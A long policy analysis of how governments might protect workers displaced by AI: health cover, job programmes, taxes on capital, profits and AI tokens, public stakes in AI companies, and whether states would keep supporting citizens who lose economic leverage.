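American employers have a particular reason to resist a shorter week, because it would raise their health insurance costs. Sperling notes that a firm with 125 workers on shorter hours would have to insure 25% more people than a firm with 100 on full hours, for the same total hours of work. He thinks the government would have to subsidise the extra cover or separate health insurance from employment.

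Tying health insurance to employment makes losing a job much more expensive for workers. Under a law called COBRA, a displaced developer can usually stay on her old employer's plan for a time, but she has to pay the employer's share as well as her own. Family cover through an employer cost about $27,000 a year on average in 2025, so 26 weeks would cost her roughly $13,500. The capped unemployment benefit in the earlier example pays her $13,000 over the same period, so insurance could take all of it and leave nothing for her mortgage.

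The labour economist Edwards calls health insurance the main obstacle to a good programme for the long-term unemployed. People can turn to Medicaid only if they are poor enough, and it now has a work requirement. For most working-age adults the test is income, which includes unemployment benefit. Some states also exclude most adults without children, however poor they are. Edwards writes that people would first have to use up their savings, which is true of many older and disabled applicants but not of most working-age adults.

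Edwards proposes enrolling people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits. Adults without disabilities are cheap to insure because most of them need little care. Some might delay returning to a job with private insurance, a risk she accepts. The change would not help people who cannot claim unemployment benefits unless the government enrolled them separately.

Cash is a poor substitute for health cover because medical costs vary so much from person to person. An extra $5,000 for every unemployed person would be more than a healthy clerk needed but would cover little of the cost of treating one with cancer. Where everyone has health cover regardless of employment, as in Britain or Denmark, a worker who loses her job keeps her cover.

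Other services can adjust automatically too. Sperling gives the example of a family that earns $80,000 and spends $20,000 of it on childcare. If the government capped the family's childcare costs at 7% of income, it would pay $5,600. If its income then fell to $55,000, the bill would drop to $3,850, and the family wouldn't have to prove why it was earning less. Childcare also gives parents time to retrain or attend interviews, though the subsidy doesn't help people without young children.

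### The economic dignity compact

Sperling combines most of these ideas into what he calls an economic dignity compact, funded by revenue from AI. It would pay for millions of jobs in care, education and similar services. It would also set a minimum standard for anyone who works or otherwise contributes, through higher wages, tax credits, paid leave and affordable care. Finally, it would help displaced workers find new careers, however they lost their old jobs, although he would accept a five-year programme for AI job losses as a first step.

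He calls the new posts "double dignity jobs" because they would give the worker decent pay and a purpose, and give someone else needed help. Unlike a job guarantee, they would not be open to everyone who asked. States and cities would hire for particular services, and new rights, such as guaranteed home care for people who need it, would create some of the jobs.

He argues that a universal payment would use up money that could be better spent. He calculates that, for about $1 trillion a year less than the largest basic income proposals would cost, the United States could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each and also pay for child allowances, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training.

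The comparison overstates the compact's cost advantage because it uses the gross cost of a basic income instead of the net cost. The 20 million jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about twice the net cost of the poverty-line income described earlier. Some of that spending would also return in taxes, and the public would get the services, but the claimed saving of $1 trillion could easily disappear.

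Twenty million is also about three times the number of Americans who were unemployed in November 2026. At today's unemployment rate, most of the workers would have to come from other jobs or from outside the labour force. Sperling is thinking of a much greater loss of work, though, and wants a programme that can grow with the disruption. A government could start with the services that have the worst staff shortages.

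Voters may prefer the compact even if it costs more. Sperling cites polling about a world where AI and robots could do almost all paid work. By two to one, Americans wanted support in that world to depend on some kind of effort or contribution.

### Would people see the work as pointless?

A public job gives people less purpose if they suspect the government invented it to keep them busy. In *Man's search for meaning: The case of Legos* (2008), Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, with a smaller fee for each additional one. Students whose finished figures stayed on the desk built about 11 on average. Those who watched the experimenter take theirs apart built about 7, at the same rates. The experiment lasted only minutes, but it suggests that people value their work less when they can see it is useless.

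Sperling replies that there is plenty of useful work that nobody currently pays for. Between 8 and 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, but there are only about 1.5 million trained support workers. Around 8 million pupils attend schools without a counsellor, and there is one school psychologist for every 1,127 pupils. He points out that even in the Depression, public employees ran travelling libraries for rural families.

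The shortages are real, but many displaced workers could not fill them quickly. A school psychologist needs years of training. Support work takes less, but it pays badly and about 40% of workers leave within a year, so wages would have to rise before it could offer a secure career. Sperling himself says that not every coder can or wants to become a carer. He cites research by David Autor and colleagues on American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Jobs in health, education and other services eventually replaced the lost ones, but they mostly went to new workers rather than former factory workers. That would be less of a drawback in the current labour market, where young people most clearly lack openings.

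The most useful services are also the hardest to combine with a job guarantee. A disabled child needs the same support worker next year, even if private firms start hiring again at higher pay. Jobs under a guarantee have to be ones that can start and stop as people come and go, such as restoring furniture or maintaining a park. Governments could therefore hire permanent care and school staff through ordinary recruitment, at wages that keep them, and use a smaller guarantee for people who still cannot find work. A displaced receptionist might start by helping elderly neighbours through the guarantee, then apply for a permanent care job if she liked the work.

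## Who pays and who owns the gains

Care jobs, wage insurance and cash floors cost money, and governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. If AI takes over a lot of paid work, governments will have more people to help and less wage income to tax. A country that AI makes richer could still afford to help them, but only if it taxes the new income or the public owns some of what produces it.

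### When there are fewer wages to tax

Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who costs it $40,000 a year with software that costs $10,000. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At that rate, the government was collecting about $13,300 a year from the clerk's job. The firm's profit rises by $30,000, and the government collects $6,300 of that through the 21% American corporate tax. The software company and the firm's shareholders may also pay some tax, but the government now has to pay the clerk's benefits.

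The same can happen to a whole country. Suppose it taxes wages at 25% and income from capital, such as profits and dividends, at 15%. If workers receive a share *s* of all income, the revenue in dollars from each $100 of output is

25*s* + 15(1 − *s*)

| Workers' share of income | Revenue per $100 of output | Growth needed to collect as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $21 | None |
| 40% | $19 | 10.5% |
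| 20% | $17 | 23.5% |
| 0% | $15 | 40% |

If workers' share of national income fell from 60% to 40%, output would have to grow by 10.5% to keep tax revenue from falling. At 2.5% growth a year, that takes about four years. The country would therefore collect more tax than before if the shift took two decades, but about 5% less if it took two years.

Keeping revenue level would not pay for any new spending, though. If displacement added $3 of spending for every $100 of original output, the country in the second row would need 26% growth to cover it. The cost of public services also tends to rise with the economy, and growth would not help keep revenue at 21% of output. To do that, the government would have to raise its tax on capital from 15% to about 18.3%.

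Some programmes depend directly on wages. Social Security, the American public pension, gets most of its money from payroll taxes. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* reports that the Congressional Budget Office already expects the programme's main trust fund to run out by 2032.

### What faster growth does to American debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how AI could change the federal budget if Congress left its policies alone. They start from an official forecast that debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% over 30 years, then add extra growth from AI:

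| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | The top fifth | 126% |
| Job losses, then new jobs | 0.5 points | The top fifth | 126% |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

Growth reduces the debt in every scenario, but never to today's level. Inequality helps the budget slightly, because people on high incomes pay higher tax rates.

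The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second, yet the debt is the same. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15% of the extra income when it all goes to capital, compared with 25.9% when the top fifth receive it in their usual mix of wages and investment income. At the higher rate, debt would fall to 81% of GDP. The 15% is a rough estimate that averages a tax of about 10% on returns from new investment and 28% on other profits, then allows for evasion.

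These forecasts are probably too optimistic about the budget. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from revenue growing faster. Pensions for people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices but not with wages. Congress has usually kept revenue and much of its spending roughly steady as a share of GDP, so it might not let those shares fall for 30 years. The forecasts also leave out the extra means-tested benefits that people without work would claim.

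### Capital, profits, spending or tokens

Governments could tax the gains from AI at several points:

| Tax on | What it covers | How people can avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Dividends, interest and gains on assets | Never selling; moving money abroad | Lowers the reward for saving |
| Corporate profits | Profits that companies report in the country | Reporting them elsewhere | Discourages it, except where profits are unusually high |
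| Consumption | Whatever people spend, from any source | Saving the money or spending it abroad | Little, if the rate stays the same |
| AI use | The text that AI models process | Counting it differently; using foreign models | Makes useful AI more expensive |

An American investor whose shares rise by $1 million owes no tax on the gain until she sells them. If she keeps them until she dies, her heirs never pay tax on that gain. Dynan and colleagues therefore put the effective tax rate on capital gains at about 9%. They cite the law professor Zachary Liscow, who proposes ending the rule for heirs and returning the top income tax and corporate tax rates to earlier levels, without any new system for valuing assets. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and use the money to exempt people earning under $100,000 from federal income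 tax.

A tax on profits does less harm to investment when it falls on a company with few competitors, because much of its profit exceeds the return investors required. But Jackson and Kanik find that if a single company controlled AI, its profits would at first be too small to maintain the living standards of displaced workers. Until those profits grew large enough, the government would also have to tax people whose skills AI had made more valuable.

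A consumption tax such as VAT taxes money when people spend it, whether it came from profits or wages. Growiec and colleagues explain that it does not discourage investment if the rate stays constant. For example, an investor might have the choice to spend $100 now or invest it and have $110 next year. If the tax takes 20% of what she spends, she can buy $80 of goods now or $88 next year, so investing still earns her 10%. A 20% tax on her investment income would reduce her return to 8%.

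However, rich people spend a smaller share of their income. Under a 20% consumption tax, a receptionist who spends all of her $32,000 would pay 20% of her income, while an investor who spends $1 million out of $10 million would pay 2%. A government could offset this by exempting a moderate amount of spending or by returning a flat sum to everyone. The tax could also fail in a fully automated economy if AI systems used much of the output for something other than human consumption.

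Several recent American proposals would tax AI use by the token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Wossnig mentions that the businessman Mark Cuban proposed a charge per token, and that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge, with the money reserved for displaced workers. But AI companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service.

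A fixed charge per token also becomes disproportionate when token prices fall. One critic says the price of a token has fallen about 200-fold a year. If a company charges $10 per million tokens, a $1 tax adds 10%. After a 200-fold fall, the price would be 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times that. A percentage surcharge solves this problem, but customers could still switch to foreign suppliers that don't collect it.

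It is also unclear how long AI software will earn enough to be worth taxing, which depends on how strongly AI companies compete. Growiec and colleagues expect the software's share of income to shrink towards zero, because companies can copy it easily while computer chips, robots or human skills remain scarce. A token tax might reduce inequality for a few years, but after that governments would need to tax the owners of the chips and robots. Wossnig instead assumes AI companies will always be able to charge well above their costs.

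Governments could also tax land and other natural resources, which can't move abroad, but these earn less than 5% of national income. Taxing that income at 50% would raise slightly less than the net cost of the poverty-line basic income described earlier.

### A public stake in AI companies

A 21% corporate tax already resembles a 21% stake in every company's profits, but Dynan and colleagues explain why actual shares might work better. Companies reduce their taxable profits to pay their shareholders more, and a government that owned shares would benefit from those payments too. Future politicians would also find it harder to give up the public's shares than to cut a tax rate, because voters may see dividends as income they have earned as owners and taxes as money taken from somebody else.

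The difficulty is getting the shares. A government could borrow to buy them. If it borrowed at 4% and the shares returned 7%, it would gain 3% a year, but it would still owe the full debt if the shares lost half their value.

A government could also take shares as a tax. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The public would get votes, board seats and eventually payments, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) report.

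OpenAI's Sam Altman has discussed giving the government a much smaller stake of 5%. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* puts this at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The table divides possible funds among 340 million Americans and assumes that they pay out 4% a year:

| Fund | Value | Value per person | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
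| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,250 | $50 |
| Enough to pay $1,000 a year | $8.5 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 |

Sanders's fund would hold shares in several companies, whose value could grow enormously or collapse. Prospect warns that the public might end up owning part of some very overpriced businesses, because AI companies invest in and buy from one another, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much real demand there is.

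The risk is more acceptable if the fund serves as insurance against job loss from AI. If AI displaces millions of people, its owners will probably have become much richer, so the fund will be valuable when people need it. The fund will lose money if AI falls short of expectations, but fewer people will need help. The insurance is imperfect because share prices could crash after layoffs have begun.

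A fund that held only AI companies would also miss many of the gains. In the clerk's case, the software company receives $10,000 a year but her former employer saves $30,000. A fund that owned part of every large company would share in both, and officials would not have to define an "AI company". It could still miss businesses that have not yet sold shares to the public. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

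Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. A government that profits when an AI company sells more has a reason to regulate it leniently. Non-voting shares would give officials less power to interfere in the business, but the financial conflict would remain.

### Giving each person an account

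A government could give every citizen an account holding shares instead of running one national fund. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, people hold claims they cannot sell or borrow against, and receive an income from them in old age. In the other, they get shares in a broad index fund at 18 and can sell them whenever they like.

Growiec and colleagues favour the first kind, which they call universal basic capital. If people could sell their stakes, those who needed money would sell to wealthier people, and ownership would become concentrated again. But a displaced receptionist can't use an account that stays locked until she is 67. If the government lets her spend it on retraining, she gets help when she needs it but loses the income her shares would have paid later. One solution would be to let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares.

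Accounts also take a long time to grow. At a return of 5% above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years and $2,400 after 18. An account paying out 4% a year would have to hold $200,000 to replace the $8,000 a year that the receptionist lost when she took a lower-paid job.

### Payments that keep up with growth

A public stake pays more as the economy grows, whereas a basic income stays the same unless the government raises it. Growiec and colleagues warn that a payment fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant. Suppose a basic income starts at $16,000, or 20% of an average income of $80,000. If the payment rose only with prices while average income grew by 3% a year after inflation, it would be 11% of average income after 20 years. With growth of 10% a year, it would be 3%. If the payment stayed at $16,000 and prices rose by 2% a year, after 20 years it would buy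 what about $10,800 buys today.

People would not be poorer in absolute terms if the payment kept up with prices. They might still struggle to afford things in limited supply, such as homes in popular cities, because everyone else would have more to spend.

The government could link the payment to total income from capital, the type of income Growiec and colleagues expect to grow fastest if AI can do all essential work. A 30% tax on capital income, shared equally, would give people the same money as a 30% public stake. But the owners would still control the companies and would have reason to hide income and lobby for slower increases. With either method, payments would fall when profits fell. If the government saved some money in good years, it could make sure the payment always kept up with prices.

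### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Two of the companies that might have to pay have published their own plans. Anthropic (2026) links its proposals for the United States to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; payments to people who have used it up or cannot find a first job |
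| Above historical peaks | New taxes and ways to share income, possibly including a basic income and public wealth funds |

The accounts come first because they need time to grow. They would build on existing federal accounts for newborns and extend to young people starting work and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Some of the funding could be shares in AI companies. Anthropic leaves open whether the companies would donate these shares or the government would buy them. The companies' existing owners would benefit from a purchase but lose money from a donation.

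At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement if they applied to every firm. It is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for the highest level. It lists possible taxes, including higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, and promises to pay its fair share.

The measures that would cost Anthropic most therefore come last, at a level of unemployment the United States has never experienced. Wages could fall a long way before then. In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI cuts many workers' pay without making anyone unemployed. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and workers' share of income, but its main trigger is unemployment. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government start buying stocks once capital's share of income passes a set level, a trigger that fits this problem better.

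OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) is more open about taxes but less specific about when to use them. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns", as Fortune (2026) reports, and exploring taxes on automated labour. It also proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Governments and AI companies would decide together how to fund it, according to Moneywise.

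This would give the companies a say in how much they pay. Goldman (2026) reports that some critics consider the plan a cover for avoiding regulation. OpenAI is also backing research on the subject, including a Tax Foundation project on how to tax an economy transformed by AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that rich people should help design such taxes because if they don't support a good version, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed ..."

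Independent economists discuss most of the same options, so the companies' interest is a reason to look closely at the amounts rather than to dismiss the options. Altman's 5% stake is a tenth of what Sanders wants, and Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models, less than a third of the rate Wossnig tests for Britain.

### When the profits go abroad

Britain can't simply demand shares in OpenAI, and its taxes may not cover the company's profits. Suppose a British medical practice pays an American company a £10,000 annual licence fee for software that costs £2,000 to run. The other £8,000 leaves the country as profit. The practice deducts the fee from its own taxable profits, so Britain collects no corporation tax on that money.

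Wossnig simulates a British economy in which many firms do this. After automation has spread, the fees come to about 13% of national output every year. He then compares several taxes:

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of British capital that foreigners own |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
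| 30% tax on the licence fees, shared among residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax, AI levy and data centres in Britain | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because the robots are in Britain, but it misses most of the lasting profit, which comes from the AI software. The levy works better because it applies to what British customers pay, wherever the company reports its profits. A wealth tax on British residents would not cover the owners, who live abroad. A wealth tax in the United States could reach the same profits, because many of the owners live there.

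The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the amounts, because Wossnig chose the size of the fees instead of estimating it from data. If AI companies gained more power to raise prices, the fees could reach a quarter of output or more. Foreign ownership rises so much in the basic model partly because AI companies there can spend their British income only on British assets. If they bought British goods instead, the country would still lose the income but would keep more of its businesses.

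Britain already has a 2% digital services tax on revenue, but such taxes have caused disputes with the United States. Treaties also limit how heavily countries can tax fees paid abroad. A British public fund could buy shares in American AI companies, though it would have to pay the market price.

Poorer countries have fewer of these options. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that if profits become concentrated in a few highly automated multinationals, corporate tax revenue could fall in all but a few leading AI countries. A levy on AI revenue would raise little where few firms buy AI. If a country spent 2% of its output on AI, a 10% levy would raise 0.2% of output.

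Some countries would lose jobs to AI and gain nothing they could tax to replace the lost revenue. Suppose American companies replace a call centre in a lower-income country with American AI. The country loses the wages, the taxes on them and the export earnings, and it has no AI purchases to tax because the buyers are abroad. Its workers may also have no unemployment insurance, since only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites.

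Governments could agree to share the tax on AI profits, but dividing it by where companies make their sales would mostly benefit countries that already buy a lot of AI. Growiec and colleagues cite an argument that if AI could do all work, people would need a basic income run by an international body. The countries where AI companies are based would then have to tax those companies to support people abroad, whereas Sanders's fund would pay only Americans.

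## Whether citizens can rely on the state's protection

Relying on protection alone assumes that the government will tax AI's profits and keep spending the money on people who have lost work, whichever party wins the next election. Several writers doubt that it would. They argue that governments look after their citizens largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need. If they are right, the state might stop paying just when people depend on it most.

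### How workers could lose their leverage

States have always needed ordinary people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this need explains much of what governments do for their citizens. A state that wanted a skilled workforce had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Employers need people too. If every medical receptionist in a city went on strike, many practices could barely open, so their owners have a reason to negotiate.

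AI could remove this influence in four steps:

1. Employers stop needing most workers. A receptionists' strike costs a practice nothing if software answers the phone.
2. Tax revenue comes mainly from AI companies and their owners, so a government loses little money when its citizens are ill, badly educated or out of work.
3. AI takes over much of policing, surveillance and defence. Rulers then worry less that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.
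4. If the government cuts benefits, the people who lose them have little to withhold in return, while the companies that pay most of the tax have a lot.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, add that because countries compete, a state that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spends it on more AI. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, who led the Brookings study of workers' capacity to adapt, wrote *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They worry most that by the time large-scale redistribution is necessary, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes that would fund it. They warn that there may be "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

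Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which citizens keep their incomes but have less and less say over what the government does. Elections could continue throughout, and people might even be well off.

In 2026, unemployment is low and governments still raise much of their money from people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where revenue comes from. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But a single occupation can lose its bargaining power much earlier than workers as a whole. Strikes by receptionists, for example, might stop working while nurses can still strike effectively.

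### Oil money in Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The closest existing case of a government that can do without its citizens' work is one that lives on oil. Drago and Laine argue that such governments tend to neglect their people because healthier, better-educated citizens earn them nothing extra. Their own examples show how much the results vary:

| Country | Government | What happened to citizens |
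|---|---|---|
| Norway | Stable democracy before it found oil | A public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person |
| Oman | Absolute monarchy | Deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | Deaths of young children fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births over the same period |

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, so oil money alone can't explain the difference between them. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers afraid of a revolt provide clinics and schools to win their people's loyalty. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, is therefore wrong to list Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

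Drago and Laine do not find Oman reassuring, because a ruler who shares money out of fear of a revolt can stop when he no longer fears one. AI surveillance and armed drones would make a revolt less of a threat to him.

Norway, which taxes oil profits at 78%, is the more hopeful case. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it as a democracy whose resource wealth plausibly benefits most citizens. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Rich democracies that tax AI would start out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea.

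However, most working-age Norwegians have jobs and pay income tax. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a windfall while the state still needs their work and taxes. The argument is about a state that no longer needs them, and no country has yet been in that situation.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that rising resource income did not generally make a country less democratic. Many oil dictatorships were already badly governed when the money arrived. But the comparison with oil could understate the danger from AI. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to educate people for other work, and AI might replace police officers, which oil cannot do.

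### Pensioners still have power

Retired people already depend heavily on the state and do little paid work, yet politicians are nervous about cutting their pensions. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell traced how the growth of Social Security helped make older Americans some of the country's most politically active citizens. When the programme was under threat, pensioners on low incomes were especially likely to act because they relied on it most. So depending on a government payment can give people a reason to organise.

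Pensioners have advantages that displaced workers might lack, though. They can say they paid for their benefits over a working life, and younger voters hope to receive the same benefits one day. A graduate who has never had a job can't say she has paid in, and older workers might not expect ever to be in her position. People her age also vote less. According to the US Census Bureau, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24.

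The law protects even pensioners less than many of them assume. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that paying into Social Security does not give a worker a contractual right to benefits, so Congress can change them. Politicians' fear of losing votes protects the programme from cuts. Poor families with children had no such protection in 1996, when Congress ended their legal entitlement to cash assistance and gave states a fixed $16.5 billion a year instead. The sum has hardly changed since, so inflation has halved its value.

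Huang and Manning would give citizens ownership of a share of AI's profits. They argue that owners are participants in the economy, while people living on a basic income can only hope that nobody reduces it. But how secure owners are depends on the kind of ownership. Alaskans often regard their oil dividend as their own money, yet in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the funding for it, and the payment fell from $2,072 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the following year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but does not oblige politicians to pay a dividend.

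Shares in a personal account would be harder to take away, because the government would have to confiscate them or tax them openly. But governments have seized property before, and an account that pays $50 a year gives its owner little independence.

Unions could also give people some influence after they stop working. A strike is useless once the employer no longer needs its workers, but a union that runs their unemployment insurance would keep them as members and could organise them as voters.

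People might also act before they lose their leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that moves towards disaster with little resistance, as each loss of influence leads to another. Jedlička expects fear of AI to provoke political movements and serious conflict, which could change how countries adopt it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

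Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They think AI could help governments predict protests and stop them before they have any effect, and could help companies influence public opinion. Resistance therefore has a better chance while employers and governments still need people. This is a reason to settle the terms of protection early, but not to assume that workers will lose.

### What workers got after Chinese imports

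Governments have failed to compensate workers even when governments needed those workers. From the 1990s, imports from China closed factories across parts of the United States. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared areas that faced more of this competition with areas that faced less. The growth in imports levelled off around 2010, but employment and income in the harder-hit areas were still lower in 2019 than they would otherwise have been. Government payments offset the loss of income "only minimally".

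The three economists had earlier estimated that, from 1990 to 2007, annual pay fell by about $549 per working-age adult for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, while government payments rose by about $58 per resident. The United States had about 1.6 residents for each working-age adult, so the payments came to roughly $90 per working-age adult, or a sixth of the lost pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance supplied only 23 cents of the $58.

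These figures are averages for whole areas, so they do not show what each displaced worker received. Part of the $58 was medical care, which people could not use for expenses such as a mortgage.

Most of the increase up to 2019 came through Social Security and Medicare, public health insurance for older and disabled people. Both programmes were already permanent, so they could pay more people without a new vote. But working-age adults could generally claim only if they were too ill to work or old enough to retire. Aid for poor households hardly increased. A healthy 45-year-old who lost her factory job could easily have received nothing after her unemployment insurance ran out.

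Lost bargaining power can't explain this failure, because American workers in the 2000s could vote, paid taxes and did nearly all the work. But the losses fell on particular towns, while the benefits of cheaper goods were spread across the country. A lasting decline in clerical work could lead to the same neglect, because most voters would still have jobs.

### Fast payments with an end date

The pandemic affected almost everyone at once, and Congress responded very differently. On 27 March 2020 it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult. The first of those payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states' old computer systems could not quickly work out a percentage of each person's pay.

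In the invented state, a receptionist who earned $40,000 a year, or $769 a week, would normally get $385 a week in unemployment benefits. The $600 supplement would have raised that to $985, more than she earned at work. The supplement expired at the end of July, when unemployment was still 10.2%, and her benefit would have fallen back to $385. Congress revived the supplement in December at $300 a week.

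About half the states withdrew from some or all of the federal benefits in the summer of 2021, mostly arguing that the money kept people from taking jobs. In *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (2021), Kyle Coombs and colleagues used bank records to compare benefit recipients in states that withdrew in June with recipients elsewhere. By early August, those in the states that withdrew had lost an average of $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings. The remaining federal programmes ended on 6 September. The Century Foundation, a think tank, had estimated that 7.5 million people would lose all their benefits.

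The expanded US child tax credit reached far more families, but it did not last either. From July to December 2021, it paid most American parents up to $300 a month per child. Congress then let the expansion lapse, and the Census Bureau's broader measure of child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022. Other pandemic aid also ended, so the loss of the expanded credit explains only part of the rise. Its end shows that a benefit can lapse even when it reaches tens of millions of voters. Six months may have been too short for families to plan around the money or organise to keep it.

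### Do promised payments hold off regulation?

A related suspicion is that AI companies talk about sharing wealth to avoid regulation. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks OpenAI's plan provides "cover for regulatory nihilism". He says its proposals would take a huge political effort, and that he would find the plan more convincing if the industry spent its lobbying money on promoting them.

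The company's record partly supports him. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, points out in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Nemitz adds that OpenAI's plan does not require AI companies to contribute to the public wealth fund it proposes.

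Promising a basic income also costs a company nothing, because only a government can create one. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* describes Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. One of its founders has said that a basic income could maintain laid-off workers' living standards.

It is harder to show that such promises have weakened regulation. OpenAI's plan also calls for audits of AI systems and incident reports. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, told Goldman that some of these were good ideas. He also criticised Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for campaigning against Alex Bores. Bores sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Semafor reports that he also supports direct payments to Americans as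 an "insurance policy" against AI's disruption. He evidently saw no need to choose between regulation and payments, and his support for payments did not stop the industry from opposing him.

Legislators elsewhere rarely mention payments at all. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to find and classify what politicians said about AI and work in 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026:

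| Response to AI and work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investing in AI and helping firms adopt it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including benefits, shorter hours and basic income | 2.3% |

In their speeches, politicians brought up regulation more than nine times as often as compensation, so talk of compensation is very unlikely to have displaced debate about regulation. Nearly all the talk of compensation came from the left, which also includes the parties keenest to restrict AI. Enthusiasm for adopting AI is more likely to draw attention away from both. The speeches also suggest that few politicians are preparing to compensate anyone, though they can't show what companies tell ministers in private. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found broad public support for regulating AI across political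 ideologies.

Payments could replace regulation more directly if a government accepted them in exchange for permission. Huang and Manning suggest that a haulage company might give shares to a public fund in return for approval of its driverless lorries. Displaced drivers would gain something, but a regulator should approve the lorries only if they are safe, and giving shares doesn't show that they are. A government could avoid this conflict by having a separate body decide on safety first, then requiring shares from every company that automates.

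### Making protection hard to withdraw

Much of the American record comes down to what happens when politicians fail to agree:

| Programme | If politicians do nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic unemployment benefits | They end on a set date | Ended in September 2021 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | It lapses | Lapsed in 2022 |
| Alaska's dividend | Nobody is paid, because it needs approval each year | Halved in 2016 |
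| Social Security pensions | Payments continue and rise with prices | Monthly payments since 1940 |

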